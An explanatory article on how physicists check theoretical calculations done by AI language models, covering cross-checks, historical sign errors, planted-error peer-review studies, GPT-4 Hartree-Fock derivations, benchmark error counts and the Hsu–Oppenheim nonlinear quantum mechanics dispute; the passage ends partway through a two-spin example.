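# Expert checking of theoretical calculations done by AI: which errors are caught and which slip through

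## Parts of a theoretical calculation and the ways to check each

A theoretical calculation works out what a set of equations implies, such as how long a pendulum takes to swing or how strongly a subatomic particle responds to a magnet. In current physics, these calculations can run to many pages of algebra and thousands of lines of code, and a single wrong sign can reverse the answer. Physicists have therefore always checked one another's work, and they now also check work done by AI. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) point out in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* that AI can produce in minutes an argument that an expert needs days to go through.

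The AI systems discussed here are language models, which are trained on text and answer in words, formulas or code. Examples include Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. An agent is a language model that can also run code, read and write files, and search, over many steps. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the output, and the model continues from there. In October 2026, a large group of particle theorists noted in *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, 2026) that agents able to do nontrivial scientific computing with little expert guidance had appeared only in the previous few months.

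The strongest agents now solve nearly all the well-posed research calculations that physicists give them. A problem is well posed when its statement and the ordinary knowledge of the field determine a single answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two sets of research-level problems after physicists repaired or discarded the faulty ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in roughly 87 percent of its attempts across the two sets, and it solved 98 percent of one set at least once in four tries. Experts still need to catch the remaining errors and to deal with problems that lack an assumption, a boundary condition or a convention, as many real research problems do at first.

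### Five parts, shown on a pendulum

The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum, the time of one full swing there and back, is T = 2π√(l/g), where l is the length of the light rod holding the weight and g is the strength of gravity. Deriving and using this formula takes five kinds of work, each prone to its own kinds of error.

The starting equations are the equations, assumptions and definitions a calculation begins with. For the pendulum, gravity gives the weight an angular acceleration of −(g/l) sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical. That equation has no simple exact solution, so textbooks replace sin θ with θ, which is nearly equal to it when the angle is small. The typical error in this part is using an equation outside the range where it holds.

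The derivation is the algebra and calculus that lead from the starting equations to the result. With sin θ replaced by θ, the pendulum has an angular frequency of √(g/l) radians per second. A full cycle is 2π radians, so the period T is 2π divided by √(g/l). It is easy to drop the 2π or invert the fraction under the root.

A convention is a choice of sign, unit, normalisation or notation that can be made freely but must stay the same throughout a calculation. For instance, writing θ for sin θ works only if angles are in radians. In *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, Lima and Arun quote Bernoulli's 1749 correction for wider swings, which multiplies the period by 1 + θ₀²/16, where θ₀ is the angle of release. For a right angle, about 1.57 radians, the factor is 1.15, but entering the angle in degrees, as 90, gives 507. The typical error with conventions is mixing two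 of them, and it is rarely this obvious.

Numerical work is whatever a computer evaluates. The exact period of the pendulum is an integral, and in its most direct form the integrand goes to infinity at the end of the swing. Lima and Arun change variables to remove this divergence. A program that sums the original integrand in coarse steps and skips the last point returns a period that is too short, with no error message.

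The last part is interpreting the result, which means saying what the formula or number describes and where it applies. The typical error is to read too much into it. For example, the pendulum formula doesn't include the angle of release, so a reader may wrongly conclude that a pendulum takes the same time to swing however wide the swing is, when the formula holds only for small swings.

Researchers who grade AI systems tend to sort errors more coarsely. In *Advancing and Evaluating AI Agents for Frontier Physics Research*, Miao, Jin and colleagues gave agents 100 tasks adapted from papers in *Physical Review Letters*. Each task would take a specialised doctoral student more than six hours to reproduce. They called an error conceptual if the agent had chosen the wrong physics, and analytical if the physics was right but the derivation, numbers, units or code were wrong. They labelled missing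 required parts separately, under coverage. The best agent, built on GPT-5.4, an older language model than GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51 out of 100, so agents then found long tasks much harder than single questions. In a simpler agent with the same language model, about half of the failures were omissions.

An omission leaves no wrong line for a checker to find. It may also be harmless. In *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics*, Hell and Thiele (2026) tested Claude on small disturbances of the early universe. They accepted answers that lacked the background equations, which determine the undisturbed state, whenever the omission didn't change the result.

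### What each cross-check can expose

A cross-check tests a result without repeating the same derivation. The easiest is a check of units. In the pendulum formula, length divided by acceleration has units of seconds squared, so its square root is in seconds, as a period should be. If the fraction under the root were inverted, the answer would be in "per second", and the check would catch the error. It would not catch a missing 2π, because 2π is a pure number and the answer would still be in seconds.

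A ruler and a stopwatch are enough to catch a missing 2π in the formula for a pendulum's period. A pendulum one metre long, swinging through a few degrees, takes about 2.0 seconds, while the formula without 2π gives 0.32. The same measurement supports the small-angle assumption, because the assumption is nearly true for small swings. By Lima and Arun's figures, the formula is off by less than 0.1 percent below about 7 degrees, and 0.1 percent is roughly what a stopwatch can resolve. At 90 degrees, the formula's period is 15.3 percent too short. Checking the units or measuring small swings doesn't reveal this error, and neither does checking the algebra, since every line after the starting equation is correct.

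A limiting case is a special value of a parameter at which the right answer is already known. For the pendulum, the case of a weight released from almost straight above the pivot does expose the assumption. The weight hardly moves at first, and the time it takes to swing grows without limit as the starting point gets closer to the top, yet the formula still gives two seconds for the metre-long pendulum. But someone has to think of that limit, and the formula gives the right result for the ones that come to mind first, stronger gravity and a longer rod.

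Symmetry is a weaker check but takes little work. A pendulum released on the left has the same period as one released on the right, so a correction for wide swings can contain a θ₀² term but not a θ₀ term. Bernoulli's correction passes this test, but it would also pass if its coefficient were 1/12 instead of the correct 1/16. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) recommends similar checks for agents, namely trivial cases, dimensional analysis and the scaling of results with physical parameters.

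The value of independent re-derivation, in which someone does the whole calculation again, depends on how independent the second calculation is. One example involves the muon, a heavier relative of the electron that behaves like a tiny magnet, whose strength theorists predict to many digits. One small contribution to that strength comes from particles of light that scatter off each other by way of short-lived particles, chiefly the pion. In the 1990s, two groups calculated the pion's share and both wrongly found it to be negative. In 2001, Knecht and Nyffeler found the same size but the correct, positive sign in *Hadronic light-by-light corrections to the muon g-2*.

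Hayakawa and Kinoshita, in *Comment on the sign of the pseudoscalar pole contribution*, traced the error in their own work to a convention. A product of two mathematical symbols equals −24 in the geometry of spacetime, where time and space enter with opposite signs, but the algebra program they used, FORM, returned +24 whatever the geometry. They had extracted the muon's magnetism from their equations in several ways, and the results agreed because every method used FORM. REDUCE, the program Knecht and Nyffeler had used, correctly gave −24.

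The other group had made a different mistake. In *Comment on the Pion Pole Part of the Light-by-Light Contribution*, Bijnens, Pallante and Prades report that they had done the calculation twice, independently, and compared the results. Both versions had the correct sign on paper, but in both the sign went wrong when they entered the overall factor into the integration program. This is a shared error, one that the producer of a calculation and its checker both make or both overlook. Because the two versions agreed with each other and with earlier results, the group saw no reason to look again. Another contribution, which a symmetry of the theory relates to a separate part of the calculation, had the right sign all along.

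Correcting the sign reduced the gap between the measured and the predicted magnetism from 2.6 to 1.6 standard deviations, according to Hayakawa and Kinoshita. They add that a calculation from 1985 had the right sign by accident, because two sign errors in it cancelled.

Two routes to an answer can also share an assumption, which is harder to spot than a shared slip. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, recommends solving a problem by two methods when nobody knows the answer, but warns that agreement is necessary but not sufficient, since both methods can contain the same conceptual error. For example, two people who both start by replacing sin θ with θ will get the same answer for a pendulum, even if its swing is too large for that approximation.

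The usual test for numerical work is comparison with a reference code, an established program whose output the new code should match. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes how a physicist supervised Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as it built a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. The finished program matches the established one to about 1 percent, though the comparison did not catch some errors made along the way. Agreement can also depend on the inputs tested. A small-angle pendulum program agrees with an exact one to better than 0.1 percent at 5 degrees but is off by 15 percent at 90. Comparison also cannot expose a mistake that the reference code also contains.

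A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, that checks every logical step of a proof written in its language. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, ranks formal proof above tests against data, simulators, instruments or conservation laws. In physics, that ranking holds for the derivation but not for the starting equations. Lean would accept a proof that a pendulum's period is 2π√(l/g) from an equation that has θ where sin θ belongs. Krippendorf and colleagues point out that Lean establishes that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, but not whether these express the intended physics or suit the system being studied. Lean does make the assumption visible, because the equation must be stated among the theorem's hypotheses. To test the definitions themselves, physicists still use the older cross-checks against known special cases, symmetries and limits.

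This strictness is useful for checking derivations. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) translated a widely cited 2006 paper into Lean, largely without AI. The 2006 paper concerns a popular extension of the standard theory of particles that has two Higgs fields instead of one. Its main theorem gave a condition under which the potential energy of the fields has a lower limit. Tooby-Smith constructed a case that meets an equivalent condition but in which the potential energy has no lower limit. The error had stood for twenty years, though it probably has little effect on later results because the case lies on the border between stable and unstable. Tooby-Smith had chosen the paper because it looked easy to translate and unlikely to be wrong.

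### What a human in the loop does

Expert supervision of AI is often called "human in the loop", a phrase that covers very different amounts of work. In the more demanding versions, a physicist approves each step before the agent takes the next. Fleming and colleagues describe a similar arrangement called the supervised research assistant, in which people guide the work, give feedback and verify it throughout. Step-by-step approval loses some of the speed that leads people to use agents.

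Sometimes the agent works alone and the physicist reads the final draft. Krippendorf and colleagues use the term "AI-blitz" for the version they see in Lean projects, in which a language model produces as much as possible with minimal intervention and a human analyses the output afterwards. The reader has to reconstruct choices that the agent made many steps earlier, and the draft may not record them.

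The physicist can also step in when work stalls. The physicist in *Physics Is All You Need?* did this, supplying a physical concept that the agent had not found on its own. This arrangement saves the most expert time, but work stalls when a test fails, so the expert does not step in if an error passes every test.

Abram interviewed four researchers and engineers in quantum science, a tiny sample. All four wanted decisions, interpretation and validation to stay with people, though they were glad to let AI write code.

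In the pendulum calculation, a physicist who approves each step sees the small-angle assumption when the agent replaces sin θ with θ, and can ask how wide the swing will be. One who reads the final draft may find only the formula 2π√(l/g). One who steps in only when the work stalls won't see the assumption, because it lets the agent finish without getting stuck.

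## Planted-error studies and the first supervised calculations by GPT-4, to mid-2025

Scientific journals also check finished drafts. An editor sends a manuscript to peer reviewers, a few experts who had no part in the work, and they report what is wrong with it. It is hard to judge how well they do this on an ordinary manuscript, because nobody knows how many errors it contains. Some medical researchers have therefore put mistakes into a text on purpose, called planted errors, and counted how many the reviewers report.

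### Reviewers and planted errors

Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. They put eight errors into a paper that the BMJ, a British general medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking for signatures changed how many errors the reviewers found. According to an editorial in the BMJ, the median was two, 16 percent of the reviewers found none, and nobody found more than five of the eight.

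Some of these reviewers did not know that they were taking part in a study, and they did not differ significantly from those who did. This matters because people who suspect an exercise might read more or less carefully.

Ten years later, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported a larger trial with 607 BMJ reviewers in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. All the reviewers received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. One group had face-to-face training in reviewing, another used a self-taught package, and a third had no training. On the first paper, before any training, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. They found 2.71 on the second and 3.0 on the third. Not everyone reviewed every paper, but *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the weaknesses of peer review, gives between 418 and 522 reviewers for each, so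 chance explains little of these averages.

Training had only a slight effect. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback and found no clear improvement in the reports, though the uncertainty was large. Adding a specialist in statistics helped. According to the review, the BMJ reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper with training and 109 without.

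In all three papers, the error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, where researchers do not assign patients to treatments truly at random. This is a standard fault of clinical trials, and reviewers presumably look for it by habit. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors to do with the context of a study. Fewer than 40 percent of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found the biased randomisation in any of the papers, compared with more than 60 percent of those who did recommend it. The reviewers who let a paper through had also found fewer errors overall, so a favourable report was weak evidence that the paper was sound.

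Editors usually ask more than one reviewer, but this helps less than it might seem because reviewers tend to find the same errors easy or hard to catch. If three reviewers each had an independent 30 percent chance of catching any given error, at least one of them would catch it about two times in three. Three real reviewers with the same average success rate will find less than two thirds of the errors, because they will tend to all catch biased randomisation and all miss the same problem of context.

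Readers also miss simple inconsistencies. An NHS summary, *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, mentions an experiment in which 260 readers missed 95 percent of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

### How far this carries over to equations

None of these papers was a physics calculation, and there are reasons to expect physicists to do better. Whether a trial's control group was suitable is partly a matter of judgement, whereas a line of algebra either follows from the line before or doesn't. Physicists can also check units, limiting cases and symmetries, which have no real equivalent in a clinical trial. Someone who repeats a derivation will find most slips in it, except those they make again themselves.

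Two hours is enough to read a long theoretical paper but not to recalculate it. Under time pressure, readers of equations, much like readers of medical papers, judge whether each step looks like the steps that usually appear at that point. A wrong condition in a theorem can go unnoticed in this kind of reading for a long time, as the one that Tooby-Smith found with Lean did for twenty years.

The pattern of what reviewers missed probably carries over to physics calculations better than the rate at which they caught errors, three in ten, which should not be taken as the rate for physicists. Biased randomisation corresponds to slips that every physicist has learned to look for, such as a dropped minus sign or a factor of 2π. Errors of context resemble errors in the starting equations, because in both cases the text can be consistent throughout and the reader needs information from outside it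 to find the error.

The journal experiments also don't measure automation bias, or over-reliance, because the reviewers had no reason to think that a machine had written the papers. Automation bias is the tendency to accept advice from a machine that one would have questioned from a person. The effect could be large, since a physicist who has approved thirty correct steps in a row has some reason to look less hard at the next one. Distrust of language models could have the opposite effect, leading a physicist to check things they would let pass in a colleague's draft. To find out which effect is stronger, an experimenter would have to show the same errors to two groups of physicists, telling one that a colleague had done the calculation and the other that a language model had.

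A peer reviewer also has to read more at one time than a supervising expert does. In the first systematic test of a language model on research calculations in physics, an expert checked the work one short piece at a time.

### GPT-4 and the Hartree-Fock method

In *Quantum Many-Body Physics Calculations with Large Language Models* (2024), Pan, Mudur and colleagues had GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, repeat Hartree-Fock calculations from 15 research papers. Physicists routinely use the Hartree-Fock method to get a first idea of how electrons behave in a new material.

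Electrons repel one another, so the motion of each depends on where all the others are, and for the electrons in a solid nobody can solve the exact equations. The Hartree-Fock method replaces the repulsion between individual electrons with an average. Suppose A and B are two fluctuating quantities whose product appears in the energy, and write ⟨A⟩ and ⟨B⟩ for their averages. The method replaces AB with

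⟨A⟩B + A⟨B⟩ − ⟨A⟩⟨B⟩.

This differs from the true product by (A − ⟨A⟩)(B − ⟨B⟩), which is small when both quantities stay close to their averages. Each remaining term contains at most one fluctuating quantity, which makes the problem solvable.

For electrons, the repulsion term is a product of four operators, two that put an electron into a state and two that take one out. There are two ways to match the first two with the last two, and Wick's theorem requires including both. Exchanging two electrons reverses the sign of their joint quantum state, so the second matching has a minus sign. The three terms above become six, three for each matching. The first matching gives the Hartree part, in which each electron is repelled by the average charge of the others. The second gives the Fock part, or exchange, which has no counterpart in everyday physics.

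A sign error here is easy to make, and checking units can't reveal it because all six terms have the same units. Checking the limiting case of a single electron can reveal it. A single electron has nothing to repel it, so the Hartree and Fock parts must cancel. With the wrong sign they add, which doubles the electron's repulsion of itself instead of removing it.

The derivation produces a formula for the energy, the Hartree-Fock Hamiltonian. The formula still contains the unknown averages, which depend on the solution, so a computer guesses them, solves the equations, calculates new averages and repeats until they stop changing. GPT-4 only had to do the derivation, but that can run to several pages, and Pan and colleagues note that people need years of study to do it reliably.

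The researchers divided the derivation into five stages for GPT-4: writing down the energy of the electrons and their interaction, rewriting it in terms of momentum, applying Wick's theorem, organizing the result into Hartree and Fock parts, and simplifying it using the symmetries of the material. Within these stages, they wrote templates for up to eleven smaller tasks. Each template contained worked examples and a set of instructions, with blanks for whatever differed from paper to paper, such as the kinds of electron involved or the name of a symbol. In the template for Wick's theorem, they instructed GPT-4 to be extremely careful about signs and the order of the indices, and to stop and report if it met an undefined symbol or two conflicting conventions.

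There were more than 76 blanks for each paper, and for the main test people made sure the entries were correct. In the pendulum example, this would be like giving GPT-4 the correct starting equations and conventions and leaving it only the derivation.

In a separate test, GPT-4 had to fill in the blanks without that help, using excerpts from the papers. It was good at picking out facts about the material and any notation stated in the excerpt. It was much worse at conventions that physicists in the field know but seldom write down, such as how to define the operators' transformation from position to momentum. On 40 blanks from the momentum stage of five papers, it scored 44 out of 100. The score rose to 80 when the prompt included one worked example, so GPT-4 was better at following a convention than at working out which one applied.

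Haining Pan, a specialist in these calculations, marked every reply in the main test. Pan scored replies 0, 50 or 100 on each of four criteria: following the instructions, mathematics, agreement with the laws of physics, and correctness of the answer. A reply got half marks for mathematics if an index was wrong, for instance, and half marks for physics if GPT-4 got the sign wrong in the momentum shift caused by a magnetic field. Replies that used GPT-4's own conventions instead of the prescribed ones got a lower mark for following instructions.

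The average over all replies and all four marks was 87.5. The mark for mathematics was above 95. Correctness had the lowest mark, as one would expect, because a fault in any of the other three makes the answer wrong. The final Hamiltonian was right for 13 of the 15 papers and had minor errors for the other two. The 2025 journal version by Pan, Mudur and colleagues gives the same average and the same number of correct Hamiltonians.

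GPT-4 scored no lower on papers that came out after its main training data ended in September 2021, or on steps whose results the papers never print. This suggests that it was not reciting papers it had seen in training, but 15 papers are too few to be sure.

### What the corrections hide

Pan marked each reply and corrected any errors before giving GPT-4 the next prompt, which contained the corrected version. This was a sensible way to test each step separately, because an uncorrected error in the second task would have spoiled the nine after it. GPT-4 reached the correct final Hamiltonian in 13 of 15 cases, but it did the last step from input that an expert had already corrected where necessary. The figure does not show how often GPT-4 could complete the whole calculation unaided.

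If a calculation has eleven steps, each with the same 95 percent chance of being right, and errors never cancel, the whole calculation has a 57 percent chance of being right. At 90 percent per step, the chance falls to 31 percent. These figures are only illustrations. The 87.5 percent average can't be used in the same way because it includes partial credit. A reply with correct physics and one wrong index could lose few marks and still make every later step wrong.

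Errors may also have clustered. If most of them came from three or four awkward papers, the calculations from the other papers would have been correct without help, and the success rate for whole calculations would be well above what the simple sum gives. GPT-4 might also have corrected an earlier error when a later expression did not simplify. Running the same 15 calculations again with the errors left in would test both possibilities, but Pan and colleagues report no such run.

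The results also do not show how reliable the expert was. Conditions for checking were close to ideal, and far better than those of a reviewer with two hours for a whole paper. Pan saw about one paragraph at a time, knew the method well, and had in one case published the original calculation. Since the papers often left out intermediate results, Pan had to derive them independently before marking. But nobody planted errors, and only one person marked the replies, so there is no measured rate of missed errors to compare with the BMJ's three in ten. Pan could also compare the final Hamiltonian with a published formula, a strong cross-check that is not available in new research.

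The comparison also worked in the other direction. In going through the calculations, the group found typographical errors in some of the published papers.

Expert marking was slow, so Pan and colleagues tried having GPT-4 mark its own replies as correct or incorrect. When they asked it to give reasons, it flagged 72.5 percent of the replies that Pan had not given full marks for correctness. Its accuracy, averaged over the correct and the incorrect replies, was 74 percent, where guessing would give 50. It must therefore also have rejected about a quarter of the correct replies. A physicist relying on it would have had many false alarms to check and would still have missed more than a quarter of the errors. Pan and colleagues called the result promising, which was fair for a first attempt, but GPT-4 could not yet replace Pan as the marker.

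Pan and several other members of the group then helped turn the exercise into a standard test. *CURIE* (2025), a collection of tasks based on long scientific papers, includes both deriving a Hartree-Fock Hamiltonian and the simpler job of finding the most general one printed in a paper.

### Views in mid-2025

By mid-2025, language models were much stronger than GPT-4, but physicists still did not trust them with a calculation. In *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2025) took a position typical of the time, hopeful about the long run but critical of existing models. They wrote that the models often made errors in algebra and calculus that spread through long derivations, that they mixed systems of units, and that their explanations could look right while omitting an essential assumption. When a problem was ambiguous, the models tended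 to pick one reading and carry on, whereas a physicist would ask what was meant.

One of their examples concerns perturbation theory, which estimates how a small disturbance changes the energy of a system whose solution is already known. A language model can easily quote the usual first-order formula, but the formula is reliable only if the disturbance couples the system's states weakly compared with the gaps between their energies. Lu and colleagues expected language models to skip that check. For example, if a disturbance only couples two energy levels, the first-order formula predicts no change in the lower one. When the coupling is a tenth of the gap, the lower level falls by about 1 percent of the gap, so the prediction is nearly right. When the coupling equals the gap, the level falls by 62 percent of the gap. The formula and its derivation are the same in both cases, so, as with the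 pendulum, a reader can find the error only by checking whether the starting assumption holds.

In another example, from programming, Claude Sonnet might be asked to simulate quantum spins in contact with their surroundings and put both on the same lattice sites, as if they were one object. The instructions did not forbid this, and the program could still run. Lu and colleagues thought that a human physicist would normally avoid this mistake. A supervising physicist should also spot it quickly, if they check the set-up as well as the output.

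*CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports how common each kind of error was. The test has 520 calculation problems on the physics of solids and liquids, which doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers adapted from textbooks. The best of 18 language models, xAI's Grok 4, got about 28 percent right. The group then used GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, to identify what had gone wrong in each incorrect answer, except for Grok 4's, because that model did not show its reasoning. The first column below adds up the counts for the other 17 models.

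| GPT-4o's label for the error | All 17 language models | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong concept or physical model | 3,763 | 294 | 147 |
| Mathematics or logic | 1,672 | 110 | 116 |
| Broken or incomplete answer | 420 | 4 | 0 |
| Misunderstood question | 411 | 12 | 15 |
| Inconsistent notation | 93 | 2 | 9 |
| Irrelevant content | 58 | 0 | 3 |
| Units or dimensions | 49 | 4 | 4 |
| Unjustified approximation | 10 | 0 | 2 |

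Wrong concepts account for 58 percent of the errors and mathematical mistakes for 26 percent. The 49 unit errors make up less than 1 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint about units by Lu and colleagues. This low share also suggests that checking units, the easiest cross-check, would have exposed few of the errors, though somewhat more than 49, because an algebra mistake can also change an answer's units.

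The labels need some caution because a language model assigned them, and in one column GPT-4o was classifying its own mistakes. The categories also overlap. The instructions gave the use of Newton's mechanics at speeds close to that of light as an example of a wrong concept, but it could equally be called an unjustified approximation, so the count of ten in the last row is surely too low. The counts for OpenAI's models o3-mini and o4-mini are identical in seven of the eight categories, which looks like a copying mistake. Wrong concepts would still have the highest total if these problems were corrected.

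That lead was already shrinking for the stronger language models. OpenAI's o3, the second best in the test, made half as many conceptual errors as GPT-4o and slightly more mathematical ones. One of o3's mathematical errors shows how hard such errors could be to see. The problem was to find the average lifetime of a heavy particle of mass M that decays into two identical light ones of mass m. The energy of the interaction is proportional to a constant μ, and the rate of decay depends on the square of a quantity called the amplitude. Because the two light particles are identical, there are two equivalent ways to match them with the two factors in the interaction, so the amplitude is 2μ. But o3 took it to be μ, so the lifetime it calculated was four times too long, with 32π in the formula where there should have been 8π.

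That answer has the correct units and behaves correctly in the obvious limiting case, where M is exactly 2m, the light particles have no energy left over to move, and the lifetime becomes infinite. Comparison with another textbook might have seemed to confirm the wrong answer, because many authors write the interaction with μ/2 in place of μ, and o3's formula is right in that convention. To find the error, a checker has to go back to the interaction as this problem states it and count the factors. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the same fourfold error, so agreement between the two models would have been misleading. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got the factor right.

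Wang and colleagues also scored answers by how closely the formula resembled the correct one, and o3 received 77.5 out of 100 for this problem. These scores agree well with expert ratings overall. But an answer that is off by a factor of four is still wrong for somebody who needs the lifetime, and its close resemblance to the correct one makes the error harder to catch.

In a later version of their paper, Lu and colleagues wrote that a supervisor who receives piles of derivations, many of them containing errors, will lose the motivation to read them and start checking mechanically, without understanding. They suggested that one language model should derive and another criticise, and that the critic should not see the first model's intermediate work, so that its judgement stays independent.

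The best language model in the 2025 test got 28 percent of textbook problems right, while GPT-5.6 Sol got about 87 percent of research-level problems right in 2026. The problems are different, so the two figures don't give an exact rate of progress, but the newer ones were meant to be harder. Wrong concepts dominated GPT-4o's errors but no longer dominate those of newer models. The tasks have also grown. GPT-4 worked through a template one paragraph at a time, while *From Paper to Program* (2026) tested agents built on language models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on turning published methods for many-particle quantum physics into working programs.

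## Autumn 2025: a published criterion that tested the wrong property

In late 2025 the peer-reviewed journal *Physics Letters B* accepted *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, by Stephen Hsu, a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University. The paper's main idea came from GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest language model, which Hsu believed was a first for a published paper in theoretical physics. He used the idea to test whether certain changes to quantum mechanics are compatible with relativity. Most of the algebra was correct, but within days of the paper's announcement Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, showed that the test checks for a different property.

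### Linear and nonlinear quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics describes a system by its state, written Ψ. The Schrödinger equation gives the state's rate of change:

iħ dΨ/dt = HΨ.

Here ħ is a constant of nature and H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy. The equation is linear because H does not depend on Ψ, so the sum of two solutions is also a solution. This is why a particle can be in a combination of two places at once and stay that way.

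Nobody knows whether nature is exactly linear or only very nearly so. In the 1980s, Steven Weinberg proposed theories in which H depends on the state. In the simplest kind, H contains a term λ⟨O⟩O, where O is some measurable quantity, ⟨O⟩ is its average value in the current state, and λ sets the strength. Because ⟨O⟩ changes with the state, so does the equation that the state obeys.

By 1991, Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had each shown that such theories allow signals to travel faster than light. David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran later proposed a version in which H at a given point depends only on average values at places and times from which light could already have reached that point. When Hsu's paper came out, the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri knew of no published proof that this version breaks causality, so the question was still open.

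### The condition GPT-5 proposed

Hsu had been testing language models by asking them about papers Hsu knew well. One was Ho and Hsu (2014), *Locality and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, which argues that nonlinearity makes widely separated systems entangled almost instantly. Entangled systems share a state that cannot be split into a separate state for each. Hsu asked GPT-5 to compare the older work on nonlinear quantum mechanics with treatments based on quantum field theory, where the state describes fields throughout space. GPT-5 suggested a formulation of field theory that Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger developed in the mid-twentieth century, and wrote the equations that became the core of the paper.

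According to relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so there is no single correct way to slice spacetime into moments. Tomonaga and Schwinger gave the quantum state on any slice, including uneven ones. One can push a slice forward in time at a point x and leave it alone elsewhere. Suppose x and y are so far apart that light can't get from one to the other in the time available. Pushing the slice forward first at x and then at y must then give the same state as doing it in the opposite order. If H(x) is the energy density at x, a linear theory meets this requirement when

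[H(x), H(y)] = 0.

The bracket is a commutator, short for H(x)H(y) − H(y)H(x), and it is zero when the order of the two operations makes no difference.

A state-dependent term N(x) complicates this. Pushing the slice forward at y changes the state, and N(x) may change with it. If δ_yN(x) stands for that change, the condition becomes

[H(x) + N(x), H(y) + N(y)] + iħ(δ_yN(x) − δ_xN(y)) = 0.

Hsu applied this condition to three nonlinear theories. The first, Weinberg's, has N(x) = λ⟨O(x)⟩O(x) and satisfies the condition as long as measurable quantities at x and y commute, a standard assumption called microcausality. In the second, N(x) depends on average values at other places at the same moment. This theory violates the condition because pushing the slice forward at y immediately alters N(x). Hsu found that the third, the Kaplan–Rajendran theory, also violates the condition.

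The result for Weinberg's theory was awkward because Gisin and Polchinski had ruled out this kind of theory. Hsu therefore also argued that nonlinear evolution gradually destroys microcausality, so that Weinberg's theory fails after all. The abstract's claim that nonlinear changes violate the condition depends on this second argument.

### One language model generates, another verifies

Hsu checked GPT-5's output using a procedure described in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, a companion to the paper. One language model produces a step of the research, and a second, which can be a separate copy of the same model or a different one, looks for faults in it. The first then revises the step, and the cycle repeats. Hsu mainly used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-Max. The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* adds that DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4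 took part in the final rounds of checking.

On the podcast Manifold, Hsu read out an example of the short instruction given to the verifier. It tells the language model that it is a world-class theoretical physicist and should check a text for errors. The model should review each equation and each step of reasoning, list the problems and summarise its findings.

By Hsu's account, the procedure did catch errors, including conceptual ones. But at one stage a language model recommended methods from axiomatic quantum field theory, a mathematically strict branch of the subject that Hsu did not work in. Hsu had to study the area before finding that the suggestion was completely wrong. Hsu explained that a physicist who knows a problem is rarely also an expert in the distant technique a language model recommends for it, and so can't quickly tell whether the recommendation makes sense.

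### Six Hamiltonians

The rebuttal, Oppenheim (2025), *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, begins with three Hamiltonians that do not depend on the state, so all three are linear. One adds up contributions from single points. Another multiplies a quantity at one point by a quantity at a different point at the same time, as with a force that acts instantly at a distance. The last also links two points, but with the delay that a signal at the speed of light would need.

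Oppenheim then replaces one quantity in each product with its average or, in the single-point case, multiplies the quantity by its average. This gives the three nonlinear theories that Hsu had tested. In the table, O and P are measurable quantities, and G is the factor that imposes the delay. The last column lists the results as Hsu and Oppenheim report them.

| What the energy links | Linear version | Nonlinear version | Condition, for both versions |
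|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a single point | O(x) | ⟨O(x)⟩O(x) | Satisfied |
| Two points at the same time | O(y)P(x) | ⟨O(y)⟩P(x) | Violated |
| Two points, with a delay | G(x,y)O(y)P(x) | G(x,y)⟨O(y)⟩P(x) | Violated |

The test gives the same result in the second and third columns of every row, whereas a test for nonlinearity should distinguish them. It instead separates local theories, whose energy density at a point involves only that point, from nonlocal ones. Two of Hsu's three nonlinear examples failed because they were nonlocal, and the third, which was local, passed.

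Kajuri, who works on quantum gravity, explains in *AI's First Physics Paper* that the two kinds of nonlocal theory fail through different parts of the formula. If the operators themselves link distant points, the commutator is not zero. If only the averages link distant points, the commutator vanishes but the terms δ_yN(x) and δ_xN(y) remain. So the new terms in the condition, which exist only in nonlinear theories, detect nonlocality hidden in the way a theory depends on the state. A local theory like Weinberg's has no such nonlocality to detect.

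### Two entangled spins

Oppenheim uses two entangled spins to show what the condition leaves out. Alice holds one spin and Bob, far away, holds the other. Their joint state is

(|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2,

with Alice's spin written first. Either spin is equally likely to be up or down, but the two are always opposite. Let Z be the quantity that equals +1 when Bob's spin is up and −1 when it is down, and give Bob's spin a Weinberg-type Hamiltonian, H_B = λ⟨Z⟩Z.

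At first ⟨Z⟩ is zero, so H_B is zero. Then Alice measures her spin and finds it up, so Bob's spin is now down, ⟨Z⟩ is −1, and H_B is −λZ. Alice's measurement has changed Bob's Hamiltonian instantly, whatever the distance between them.

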